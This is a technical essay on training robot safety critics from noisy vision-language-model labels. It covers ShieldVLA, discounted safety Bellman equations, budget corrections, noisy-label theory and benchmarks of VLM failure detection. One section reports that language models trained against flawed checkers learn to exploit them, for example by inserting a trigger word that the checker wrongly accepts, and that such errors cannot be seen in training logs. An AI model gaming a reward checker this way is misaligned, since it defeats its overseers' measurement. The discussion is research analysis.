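Traditional solvers store $V$ on a grid of states and need a known model of how the robot moves. Their memory use grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits them to about five variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). The full theory is also stricter than most learned versions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a game against worst-case disturbances, whereas ShieldVLA takes the worst case over time but averages over the possible next states.

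Reinforcement learning can estimate $V$ from experience without a grid, but the one-step equation alone doesn't pin the value down. For a robot parked where the margin is 0.5, the equation becomes $V=\min\{0.5,V\}$. That holds for 0.5 but also for −3, so a critic that starts at −3 never has to change. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version, now called the discounted safety Bellman equation:

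$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\}$$

Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, there is a 10% chance that the episode ends at the current step and only the present margin counts. For the parked robot, one update now moves the estimate from −3 to $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-3)=-2.65$. Each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches 0.5 from any starting point.

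### What one wrong label does

Suppose a robot passes through three states with true margins of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, and has no choice of action. The discount is 0.9, and the last state's value is its own margin. Working backward, the middle state's value is $0.1\times0.4+0.9\times(-0.2)=-0.14$, and the first state's value is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-0.14)=-0.076$. All three values are negative, so the critic gives a warning two steps before the violation.

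Now suppose the VLM misses the violation and the last frame gets a margin of +0.1.

| | First state | Second state | Last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Value with correct labels | −0.076 | −0.14 | −0.2 |
| Value if the last label is +0.1 | 0.167 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

One wrong label makes all three states look safe. The critic receives no other training signal that the first two were dangerous, because their own margins were correctly positive.

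With a summed cost, the same three states have costs of 0, 0 and 0.2, and the discounted total from the first state is $0.81\times0.2=0.162$. The missed label reduces this total to zero, so a sum is no better than the worst margin when only one frame shows the danger. If a longer violation has ten frames of equally bad contact and the VLM misses one, the sum loses about a tenth of its total, while the worst margin hardly changes because nine bad frames remain.

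False alarms have the opposite effect. If the last state is safe but its label is −0.2, a summed cost rises by only 0.162, which is small compared with the budget of 3.0 per episode that ShieldVLA uses for its wheeled robot. But the same label makes the critic's value negative in all three states. A wrong label changes a sum in proportion to the error, but it may leave the worst margin unchanged or reverse the safety judgment for every state leading up to it. ShieldVLA's robot-arm task is vulnerable to such reversals because an episode ends as soon as the arm touches the obstacle, and contact may be visible in only one frame.

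### How far ahead the critic can warn

Even with perfect labels, discounting limits how early the critic can warn. If the margin stays at 0.5 until a violation of −0.2 that the robot can't avoid, the value $n$ steps beforehand is:

$$V_n=0.5-0.7\,\gamma^{n}$$

ShieldVLA uses a discount factor of 0.95 for the wheeled robot and 0.99 for its other tasks. At 0.95, the value becomes negative at most 6 steps before the violation, or 0.6 seconds for that robot. At 0.99, it becomes negative at most 33 steps before. Earlier than these points, the value is positive even when a violation is unavoidable. Tayal and Nambi say a non-negative value means the robot can stay safe indefinitely, which is true only without discounting.

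Training adds its own delay, because each update passes information about a violation back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on simulated humanoid robots, using safety signals from the simulator rather than a VLM. After 2,000 training steps, a critic trained with the discounted one-step equation wrongly judged as safe 49% to 60% of the states that led to a violation. The researchers' alternative uses the worst signal over a randomly chosen stretch of recorded steps, often dozens long, and relies on the critic's own estimate only after that stretch. This reduced the error to between 0.2% and 6.5%. When they shortened the stretch to one step and removed the discount, the error returned to between 47% and 60%, so slow propagation probably caused most of it.

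ShieldVLA uses the one-step equation, though it trains for much longer. Looking further ahead might help it, but VLM labels are noisier than a simulator's signals. If each safe frame independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a stretch of 100 such frames would contain at least one 63% of the time, and that one frame would set the training target for the whole stretch.

### Five questions about each frame

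ShieldVLA gets its margins from a VLM that assigns a severity between 0 and 1 to each question in a rubric. The prompt describes several severity levels in words. The table gives the wheeled robot's version of the rubric.

| Question | Weight | Description of a score of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity: how close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | It dominates the image |
| Heading: is the obstacle in the robot's path? | 4 | It is directly ahead |
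| Contact: is the robot touching it or about to? | 5 | The image shows little else |
| Occlusion: could part of an obstacle be hidden? | 2 | One is probably just out of view |
| Clearance: how much room is left to steer? | 3 | There is no gap to drive through |

The raw severity $\rho$ is the weighted sum of the five scores, so it ranges from 0 to 19. A frame with scores of 0.6, 1.0, 0.3, 0 and 0.3, in the table's order, has a severity of $3+4+1.5+0+0.9=9.4$. The developers chose the weights by hand.

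They prefer separate questions to one overall rating because two frames that are dangerous in different ways can get the same rating, and the rating scale tends to drift from scene to scene unless each level has a description. If the cost is wrong for some kind of frame, they can also find the question responsible and rewrite it without changing the others.

For the household tasks, the questions cover SafeVLA's five kinds of unsafe behavior. The blind-spot question depends on whether the robot saw an object earlier, but the VLM receives only the current frame. The published prompt also opens with a statement that the simulator has detected a collision or violation, which is false for an ordinary frame and could inflate the VLM's scores.

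### One safety label for a whole episode

A severity of 9.4 doesn't yet indicate whether a frame is safe. To find the dividing line, Tayal and Nambi copy each episode's single safe-or-unsafe label to every frame in it and fit a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\rho)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}},\qquad \hat\ell=-(a\rho+b)$$

The margin $\hat\ell$ is zero at the severity where the curve gives a probability of one half, positive below it and negative above it. If the fit gave $a=0.4$ and $b=-3$, the margin would be zero at a severity of 7.5, and the frame with severity 9.4 would have a margin of −0.76. The fit gives the two classes equal total weight, however many frames each contains.

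Copying an episode's label to all its frames creates a lot of noise. A robot that drives safely for 90 steps and then scrapes a wall for 10 contributes 100 frames labelled unsafe, and 90 of those labels are wrong. The curve therefore estimates the chance that a frame comes from an unsafe episode, not the chance that the frame itself is unsafe.

For example, suppose 5% of frames in safe episodes and 20% of frames in unsafe episodes have high severity, and the rest have low severity. With the classes balanced, a low-severity frame has a probability of $0.80/(0.80+0.95)$, or 46%, of coming from an unsafe episode, which gives it a margin of only 0.17. For a high-severity frame, the probability is 80% and the margin is −1.39. Even if every low-severity frame were harmless, those frames would be barely on the safe side of the boundary.

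RLSF also copies labels, and *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* proves that it errs only on the cautious side. That proof doesn't carry over to ShieldVLA because it relies on a classifier that can give each state its own answer, while ShieldVLA's curve can only place one dividing line on the severity scale. If the VLM rates a collision as mild, the frame gets a positive margin no matter how many episodes are labeled correctly. The developers' tests found the scores only slightly better than chance at separating safe frames from unsafe ones, and fitting the curve's two parameters can't improve how the scores order the frames.

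The episode labels also limit which hazards the system can learn. If they come from a contact sensor, an episode in which the robot carries a cup over a laptop without spilling it counts as safe, and so do all its frames. A person could label the episodes instead, and the 256 in the wheeled-robot dataset would not take long to review.

An alternative to copying is to learn which steps account for the label. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network that gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of these factors is the probability that the episode is still free of violations. Factors of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.2 multiply to 0.19, with the third step accounting for most of the drop. A step that is common in both safe and unsafe episodes gets a factor near 1. The network also keeps a running summary of the episode, so the same state can get a different factor depending on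 what came before.

TraCeS can also use labels from checkpoints. If an episode was safe up to step 20 and unsafe by step 40, the first violation happened between those steps, so the search narrows without anyone labelling each frame. Low and colleagues trained policies this way on 12 simulated control tasks, but their labels came from the simulator's true cost. The method doesn't require simulator labels, so a VLM could supply them instead. However, if the VLM wrongly labelled a checkpoint unsafe, the network would still attribute the violation to a safe step.

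### Training the critic from a replay buffer

ShieldVLA's critic $Q(o,a)$ takes a camera image and an action, and predicts the worst margin from then on. For the wheeled robot, an existing image network with fixed weights turns the image into 1,280 numbers, and two hidden layers combine these with the action's two numbers. The policy is a separate, much larger model.

As the policy practises, the program stores each image, action, margin and next image in a replay buffer that holds up to 500,000 of them. The critic then trains on random samples from this store, taking four small steps for each policy update. Its target for a sample is:

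$$y=(1-\gamma)\,\hat\ell(o)+\gamma\,\min\big\{\hat\ell(o),\ \bar Q(o',a')\big\}$$

Here $o'$ is the next image, $a'$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. With the buffer, the critic can train many times on a rare collision that would be used only once if training relied on the policy's latest attempts. Training the critic alongside the policy also keeps its training data up to date with the situations the policy now reaches.

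The last frame of an episode has no next image, and the paper's text sets the frame's target to its own margin. The printed formula instead gives $(1-\gamma)\hat\ell$. If the code followed the formula, the last value in the three-state example would be −0.02 instead of −0.2, and the middle state's value would rise to 0.022. A correctly labelled violation would then disappear from both earlier states.

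### A gate between reward and recovery

The critic doesn't supply a cost for the policy to trade against reward. Instead, it decides what the policy learns from each frame. If $\bar a$ is the policy's average action for an image and $\delta$ is a small threshold, the loss is:

$$L=\begin{cases}L_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } Q(o,\bar a)>\delta\\[2pt] -\beta\,Q(o,\bar a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

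On frames that pass the test, the policy trains on task reward alone. On the others, it trains only to raise the critic's value for its action. If the critic returns a higher value for a slight left turn than for driving straight, the update moves the policy toward turning left. VLM-SAFE's gate can only weaken the effect of reward in a dangerous state, whereas this one also indicates which action is safer.

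The thresholds range from 0.05 to 0.2, depending on the task. In the low-severity example, a margin of 0.17 would be below the simple car's threshold of 0.2, so the gate would trigger recovery even on harmless frames. Mislabelled frames can cause the opposite mistake. After the missed violation in the three-state example, the values of 0.167, 0.13 and 0.1 would all be above a threshold of 0.05, so the policy would keep pursuing reward until the collision.

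ShieldVLA still has a cost budget, and the coefficient $\beta$ responds to it like a Lagrange multiplier. However, $\beta$ affects only the frames that fail the critic's test, which protects ordinary driving from an excessive penalty. If the critic wrongly passes a frame, increasing $\beta$ does not correct the policy there.

### New questions from a larger model

Before policy training starts, Tayal and Nambi look for gaps in the rubric with a loop they call refinement-through-differentiation. They score about 160 robot positions, chosen to include many dangerous ones, and find pairs in which a frame labelled unsafe has a higher margin than one labelled safe. A 72-billion-parameter VLM receives both frames and the current rubric, and proposes a question that would have distinguished them. The program merges duplicate proposals, adds those with the most votes to the rubric, and scores the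 positions again.

For the wheeled robot, the larger model's proposed questions were how close the robot is to the obstacle's edge (17 of 30 pairs) and how far the obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint (13 of 30). The developers connect these questions to a failure in which the VLM rates an image as safe when the camera is right up against an obstacle. For the household robot, the proposed questions were about obstruction of the path ahead and distance to the nearest obstacle.

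All four added questions are about distance or blocked space, which the rubrics for the wheeled robot already covered. After refinement, questions about dangerous, fragile and precarious objects fell from 74% of the household rubric's points (14 of 19) to 52% (14 of 27). The loop may be correcting real mistakes, but it also moves the score toward something a simulator could measure. The pairs depend on the copied episode labels, so some "unsafe" frames are probably harmless, and the larger model then has to explain a difference that doesn't exist.

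### The VLM calls that remain

One round of refinement takes about 15 minutes of proposals and 6 minutes of rescoring. After training, the policy runs without the VLM or the critic.

Although the critic compresses the VLM's judgments into a small network, the published algorithm still queries the VLM on every new batch of frames during training. The critic's target includes the margin of each frame the robot visits, and the critic can't supply that margin because it predicts future violations rather than rating the current image.

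The paper's account of computing time doesn't fit this algorithm. It describes the scores as computed before training or cached during data collection, but labelling every step would take far longer than the training times it reports. The developers may have scored only some of the frames, but the paper doesn't explain how the rest would get their margins. A frame-by-frame student could learn from the 25,600 labelled frames and supply $\hat\ell$ for the others. Its mistakes would then pass through the same minimum as the VLM's.

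### Latent safety filters

Latent safety filters already include a critic that predicts future violations. Nakamura and colleagues train a world model and a failure classifier $\ell(z)$, which reads the model's latent state $z$ and learns from images labelled safe or unsafe. The critic then learns from imagined futures. The world model predicts the next latent state, the classifier supplies a safety margin, and the safety Bellman equation combines them. Once the classifier is trained, the critic can learn without more labelled frames or more real accidents.

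In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recorded failure, the classifier flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The critic's value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier could not have flagged the tipping, because its labels marked only fallen blocks.

After training, the filter uses the critic to check each action the robot proposes. It predicts where the action would lead, and if the critic's value there is too low, it substitutes an action from a second policy trained only for safety. In the same task, this reduced the share of attempts that toppled a block from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all other attempts. A different critic, trained to estimate the discounted risk of a violation, was very sensitive to its threshold. At a threshold of 0.1,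 28% of attempts toppled a block and 4% ended without the robot lifting the green one. At 0.05, those figures were 22% and 70%.

This design depends on the world model. In a driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on data that contained no right turns, and the critic then judged states to be unsafe if a right turn was the only way out. That error was cautious, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns more generally that prediction errors can spread into the safety value. Its method compares predicted latent states with those inferred from the next observation, and uses the lowest value within a range that widens as the errors grow. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out a drawback of greater caution. If the latent state doesn't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, a filter strict enough to block the dangerous one must also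 block the safe one.

A fixed classifier also limits the filter to one definition of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image of what the robot should avoid, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* trains a single critic that takes the constraint as text.

Either kind of filter could be trained on VLM labels, but these studies used other sources. Nakamura and colleagues labelled their images of the Skittles bag by hand, and only suggest that a VLM could do it instead. The text-conditioned filter's critic was trained on distances from the simulator, because none of the eleven VLMs tested as failure detectors was judged reliable enough.

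## What theory says about wrong labels in a safety constraint

The most accurate of those eleven VLMs flagged 56.4% of the images that showed a failure (its failure recall) and passed 95.2% of the images that didn't (its specificity). A robot whose safety constraint relies on labels like these trains to meet a different limit from the one its developers chose. Some algebra shows how much the two limits differ and when the developers can correct for the difference.

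### The reported violation rate

Assume first that the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the state is truly unsafe. A violation then has a 43.6% chance of going unflagged whether it involves a knife or a laptop, in any room and from any camera angle. A safe state always has a 4.8% chance of a false alarm. If $p$ is the true share of steps with a violation, the reported share is:

$$p_{\text{reported}}=(1-\text{specificity})+(\text{failure recall}+\text{specificity}-1)\,p=0.048+0.516\,p$$

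*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who used it to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

| True violation rate | Reported rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 38% |
| 9.9% | 9.9% | 56% |
| 20% | 15.1% | 75% |

False alarms make the robot look more dangerous than it is when violations are rare, and missed violations make it look safer than it is when violations are common. The two effects cancel at a violation rate near 9.9%.

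Suppose the developers allow 25 violations per 1,000 steps. A perfectly safe policy still has 48 reported violations per 1,000 steps, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps and the step size is 0.05, the multiplier rises by an average of $0.05\times(48-25)=1.15$ after every batch. Theory for constrained reinforcement learning often assumes that some policy meets the budget with room to spare, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) gives the learner such a policy at the start. That assumption fails here because no policy meets the budget on reported cost.

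Perfectly safe policies all have the same expected number of false alarms, so in principle a learner could still use reward to choose between them. But if false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 7 from one episode to the next. With a multiplier of 100, that becomes a random variation of about 700 units of reward, which makes learning from reward very slow.

A generous budget has the opposite problem. A limit of 200 reported violations per 1,000 steps would allow about 295 true ones.

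### Resetting the budget

Developers who know the two error rates can use the formula to adjust the budget. Since $0.048+0.516\times0.025=0.0609$, a limit of about 61 reported violations per 1,000 steps allows exactly the policies with at most 25 true ones, so the best policy is the same as with perfect labels. The multiplier settles at about 1.94 times its usual value, because each extra true violation adds only 0.516 reported violations on average.

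Another option is to correct the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) replaces each observed reward with a surrogate whose average equals the true reward. Applied to these costs, the method would give a flagged step a cost of 1.845 and an unflagged step a cost of −0.093. The average cost would then be $0.564\times1.845-0.436\times0.093=1$ for a true violation and zero for a safe step.

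The two corrections are equivalent for episodes of fixed length but differ when a crash ends the episode. A robot that works safely for 1,000 steps collects 48 false alarms on average, while one that crashes at step 100 collects fewer than 5 and adds 0.564 for the crash, so crashing gives a much lower expected total cost. The surrogate costs fix this because extra safe steps no longer add to the expected total, but resetting the budget doesn't. Both corrections rely on a cost that adds up over steps, so neither applies to ShieldVLA's critic, which tracks the worst moment ahead.

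Either correction also works only if failure recall plus specificity exceeds 1. A VLM that called every image safe, whatever the robot did, would have a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of language-model training with random errors, finds that when the equivalent sum is 1 or less, more training leaves the model no better or makes it worse.

### How precisely the error rates must be known

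The two error rates come from a test with only 250 images of each kind. The false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7.5% from sampling error alone, a wide range compared with the budget of 2.5%. At a real rate of 2.2%, the limit of 61 would allow up to 72 true violations per 1,000 steps, while at 7.4% even a perfectly safe policy would exceed it. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,000 independent safe frames with known true labels.

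Robot frames are rarely independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, reports a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. If a VLM's errors were equally correlated within an episode, ShieldVLA's 9,344 household frames from 200 episodes would measure the VLM's error rate about as precisely as 370 independent frames.

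Even a precise estimate of a judge's error rates can be wrong for a new policy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, recall plus specificity minus 1 was 0.094 on the first model's answers and 0.382 on the second's. When Fiedler applied a single correction to both models' biology results, one comparison ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. A robot's policy changes throughout training, so a correction measured on its early behavior may not suit its later behavior.

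### Two routes with different blind spots

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a shelf through a main corridor or through a passage lined with glass cabinets. The VLM detects most violations in the corridor but often misses contact with glass. If half the violations in the accuracy test came from each place, the average recall would still be 0.564. The false-alarm rate is 4.8% in both places.

| Per 1,000 steps | Main corridor | Glass passage |
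|---|---|---|
| True violations | 20 | 80 |
| Failure recall | 0.928 | 0.200 |
| Reported violations | 65.6 | 60.2 |
| Meets the true budget of 25? | Yes | No |
| Meets the reset budget of 61? | No | Yes |

The reset budget rules out the safe corridor and allows the dangerous passage. A policy that divides its time between the two would have to spend at least 86% of its steps in the passage to meet the limit. Raising the multiplier favors the passage even more, because its reported cost is lower. No other budget helps, since any limit that allows the corridor's cost of 65.6 also allows the passage's 60.2.

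The formula still holds within each route if the developers use that route's own recall. For the passage, $(0.0602-0.048)/(0.200-0.048)$ gives the correct rate of 8%, or 80 violations per 1,000 steps. Using the average figures gives an estimate of 24 per 1,000, which looks acceptable. Developers can correct errors that vary by place if they know which places matter and measure the recall in each. But they would also have to do this for every kind of object, camera angle and lighting that changes the error rate.

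Uneven errors don't always reverse the ranking. The passage is four times as dangerous as the corridor, so it looks safer only if the VLM misses most of the violations there. If recall in the passage were above about 27%, the corridor would have the lower reported cost, and some budget would allow the corridor but not the passage.

False alarms can also depend on location. If the VLM mislabeled a harmless rack of knives as a hazard in 20% of frames, it would record 200 violations per 1,000 steps for a safe robot working beside the rack. Training would then push the robot away from a useful workspace, which would reduce reward rather than safety.

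### When a VLM score only changes the budget

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, an audit of safety scores from CLIP, state the general condition in an appendix. They consider a score $u$ that a method adds to the true cost $c$ with weight $b$. Suppose the average score is the same straight-line function of the average true cost for every possible policy, $\mathbb{E}[u]=k\,\mathbb{E}[c]+h$. As long as $1+bk$ is positive, a budget of $d$ on the combined cost is equivalent to:

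$$\mathbb{E}[c]\le\frac{d-bh}{1+bk}$$

With the VLM's figures, $k$ is 0.516 and $h$ is 0.048. Adding its labels to an accurate cost at a weight of 1, with a budget of 100 per 1,000 steps, would have the same effect as ignoring the VLM and lowering the budget to 34. Adding a VLM score might therefore reduce a method's reported violations even if the score provides no information about particular states. When the VLM's labels are the only cost available, this equivalence is useful because resetting the budget depends on it.

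The straight line must hold for every policy, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether it does for their scores. It fails in the two-route example, where switching from the corridor to the passage raises the true cost but lowers the reported cost.

The same audit gives some reason to expect such failures. When the researchers rendered identical moments of a racing simulation through four cameras, the CLIP score clearly dropped before contact only in the driver's view. In a navigation task, it dropped only in the two overhead views. These scores came from a frozen model with no student involved, but they show that the error can depend on the camera as well as the hazard.

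### Random and systematic errors in language-model training

The largest body of evidence on this distinction comes from language models trained with an automatic checker of their answers. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to passing an unsafe state. Gupta and Joshi use the same linear formula for rewards and conclude that whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's errors matters more than how often those errors occur.

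In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions randomly flipped, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) instead tested systematic errors on arithmetic tasks. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python", the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it because the expected gain was too small.

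Language-model training usually compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question, so a constant rate of wrongly accepted answers cancels out. A robot's safety budget is a fixed number, so the 4.8% of false alarms doesn't cancel. But a robot can only exploit a blind spot it can physically reach, whereas a language model can exploit one by inserting a word into any answer.

Knowing the average error rates does not fix systematic errors in language models either. Gupta and Joshi describe a correction that worked when label errors depended only on whether an answer was right. It failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

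Developers also cannot find such errors by studying the training log. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the log has the same statistical distribution whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, because the truth affects the log only through the checker. Their proof assumes that the checker never rejects a correct answer, which in a robot would mean no false alarms. Without this assumption, even more sets of correct answers would be consistent with the log, so the errors would be no easier to detect. A contact sensor could provide other evidence, but not for most of the hazards that motivate using a VLM.

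Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. For a robot, a person could review frames that the VLM passed as safe. In the glass passage, about 64 of every 940 such frames would be violations, so a reviewer who checked 100 at random would find about seven violations. In the corridor, the reviewer would probably find none. The frames have to come from the current policy, since an earlier one may never have used the passage.

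### When a student averages out its teacher's errors

Distillation puts a student model between the VLM's labels and the constraint, and the student may remove some of the label errors. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues analyse the most favourable case. They assume that examples are independent, that each label flips independently with a probability that depends only on the true class, and that the two flip probabilities are known and sum to less than 1. The VLM's error rates, 0.436 and 0.048, sum to 0.484, so they meet the condition on the sum.

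Under these assumptions, a student that learns the average label returns about 0.564 for every clear violation and 0.048 for every clearly safe frame. It therefore ranks every clear violation above every clearly safe frame, even though the teacher mislabels 24% of a balanced set. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues show in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that developers can train for a good ranking without knowing the error rates. A cost budget also depends on the scale of the scores, so it still needs the correction.

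The scale also matters if the student has to return a yes-or-no answer. The formula of Natarajan and colleagues moves the dividing line from a true violation probability of 0.5 to:

$$\frac{0.5-0.048}{0.516}\approx0.88$$

Suppose a group of frames look alike to the student, and 80% of them are violations. The VLM flags only $0.048+0.516\times0.8=46\%$ of the group, so a student that predicts the majority label calls every frame in it safe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* uses a cut-off of one half, so its method would assign these frames no cost if the VLM labelled single steps. Lowering the cut-off on the label probability to 0.306 restores the correct decision.

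Robot data break most of these assumptions. Neighbouring frames are not independent. Methods that copy an episode's label to every frame mislabel safe steps just before a crash far more often than safe steps elsewhere. The VLM's errors also depend on what the image shows. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues against treating a teacher model's errors as random, because no outside process flips the labels. In the paper's setting, the teacher gives the same input the same answer every time, so it repeats any mistake it makes on that input.

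A student can still correct such a teacher's mistakes if the wrongly labelled frames have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose glare hides a knife in a few frames of a movement, but the VLM detects it in the frames before and after. A student that gives similar images similar scores will tend to flag the whole movement. If the VLM misses a glass in every frame, the student has no correct neighbours to learn from and will reproduce the mistake.

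Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Among frames of one true class, let $e_T$ be the teacher's error rate, $m$ the share on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and $u$ the share on which the student's answer changes between neighbouring frames. The student's true error rate $e_S$ then satisfies:

$$e_S\le m+e_T\Big(1-\tfrac32c\Big)+\frac{2e_T}{1-2e_T}\,u$$

The number $c$ measures how well the right and wrong labels are mixed. Any large group of correctly labelled frames that the student also gets right must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled frames. Those neighbours' share of all wrongly labelled frames must be at least $c$ times the group's share of all correctly labelled frames. With no mixing and a perfectly stable student, the bound is the teacher's error plus the disagreement. At $c=2/3$, the middle term is zero. The theorem also requires the teacher to be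 right more than half the time and the student to agree with it fairly closely.

The last term is a serious obstacle here. Instability on 5% of frames adds 1.25 percentage points to the bound if the teacher mislabels 10% of violations, but 34 points if it mislabels 43.6%. The researchers' experiment on film reviews was consistent with this. Their teacher labelled a review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often. It mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered, while the student mislabelled 4%. On the positive reviews, the teacher's error rate was 33% and the student's was 35%. The student figures are the worst of five training runs.

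How long the student trains also matters. *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023) finds that students in language tasks fit the teacher's more accurate labels first, and can then outperform the teacher on the noisier ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a simple image network teaching a more powerful one. It proves that with abundant data the student can correct the teacher's wrong labels early in training, and observes that further training can undo this. Stopping at the right moment requires some true labels, because the student's agreement with the teacher may keep improving as it starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

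In robot distillation the student is usually the weaker model. The video-scoring student in *ROBOALIGN-R1*, for example, has about one-eightieth as many parameters as its teacher. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses students and teachers in linear regression, a much simpler setting. On the patterns a student learns, it copies the teacher's error, and whatever the teacher cannot represent limits the student's accuracy. The student picks up little of the teacher's noise on patterns it doesn't learn, but if a rare hazard is one of those patterns, the student presumably learns little about the hazard either.

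A small student may still average out some systematic errors if its input differs from the teacher's, as it does in VLM-SAFE. If glare on the front camera makes the VLM miss pedestrians in some frames, those errors look random to a student that receives only the overhead image. But if the glare always occurs at the same junction, the student can learn to treat that junction as safe.

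## How accurate the VLM's safety labels are

A student copies its VLM teacher's labels, so their accuracy matters. Several studies from 2026 compared VLM safety labels with contacts recorded by a simulator or with human judgments. In tests of physical contact, even the strongest models missed nearly half of the violations or more, and some smaller models missed all of them. The recurring problems were that some VLMs gave the same answer for every image or the same score to every question in a rubric, and that some labels changed with the wording or the camera view. The studies did not test a student, so their results apply only to the labels it would learn from.

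### Eleven VLMs on the same 500 images

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested the VLM on simulated scenes in which a robot arm moved bowls and groceries around a black book, a milk carton and a wine bottle. Each prompt named one or two of these objects for the robot to avoid and showed a single moment from two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. The VLM had to answer "failure" or "not failure". The test covered 250 failures and 250 safe moments, and the correct answers came from the simulator's records.

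The table also includes results from two related tests, one with 500 pairs of images and one with 276 short clips.

| VLM | Accuracy, single images | Failure recall, single images | Safe images passed | Accuracy, pairs | Failure recall, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 75.8% | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 55.2% | 77.6% | 51.2% | 18.0% |
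| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.0% | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 6.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 60.6% | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 5.8% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 53.6% | 9.2% | 98.0% | 50.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.4% | 30.0% | 74.8% | 54.4% | 23.3% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 50.8% | 1.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 50.6% | 1.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |

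Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model trained for robotics, was the most accurate overall and found 141 of the 250 failures (56%). Its true recall could be between about 50% and 63% from sampling error alone, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini may be just as good at finding failures. GPT-5.4-mini is clearly worse on safe images, raising false alarms on 22% of them, compared with 5% for Gemini.

Some of the missed failures may not have been visible in the images. The dataset's videos are only 256 pixels on each side, and a light touch can look the same as a near miss. The researchers report no human score on the same images, so the test can't separate the VLMs' mistakes from missing visual evidence. The prompt also counts an object that has visibly moved as a failure, while the simulator's label requires contact or toppling. If the robot had pushed the bottle and left it standing, a VLM that labeled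 this a failure would have been scored as giving a false alarm. This mismatch could lower the scores on safe images, but it doesn't explain the missed failures.

Part of the difficulty is that VLMs often misidentify the object the gripper is holding or the one closest to it. A VLM will struggle to judge whether a wine bottle is safe if it can't tell whether the robot is holding the bottle. When asked which object the gripper was holding, Gemini answered correctly 74% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 46%. For the object closest to the gripper, the figures were 73% and 52%.

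### Comparisons and short clips

GPT-5.5 scored highest at comparing two images, but its accuracy was only 65.2%. Half of the pairs contained one failure and one safe moment. The rest contained either two safe moments, which differed in how close the gripper was to the object, or two failures, which differed in severity. Some models chose the image in the same position at least 90% of the time. The researchers had randomized the order, so these models were about 50% accurate.

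Short clips didn't help either. Each clip contained ten frames, covering about one second of movement, and counted as a failure if any of its frames did. Gemini's accuracy was 54.7%. About 68% of the clips were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been more accurate than all eleven models. Even a correct answer would not identify which of the ten frames contained the violation.

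The researchers therefore consider single-image labels the most useful of the three formats. They describe VLMs as promising only as "weak annotators", whose noisy labels a separate network might learn from.

### The same answer for every image

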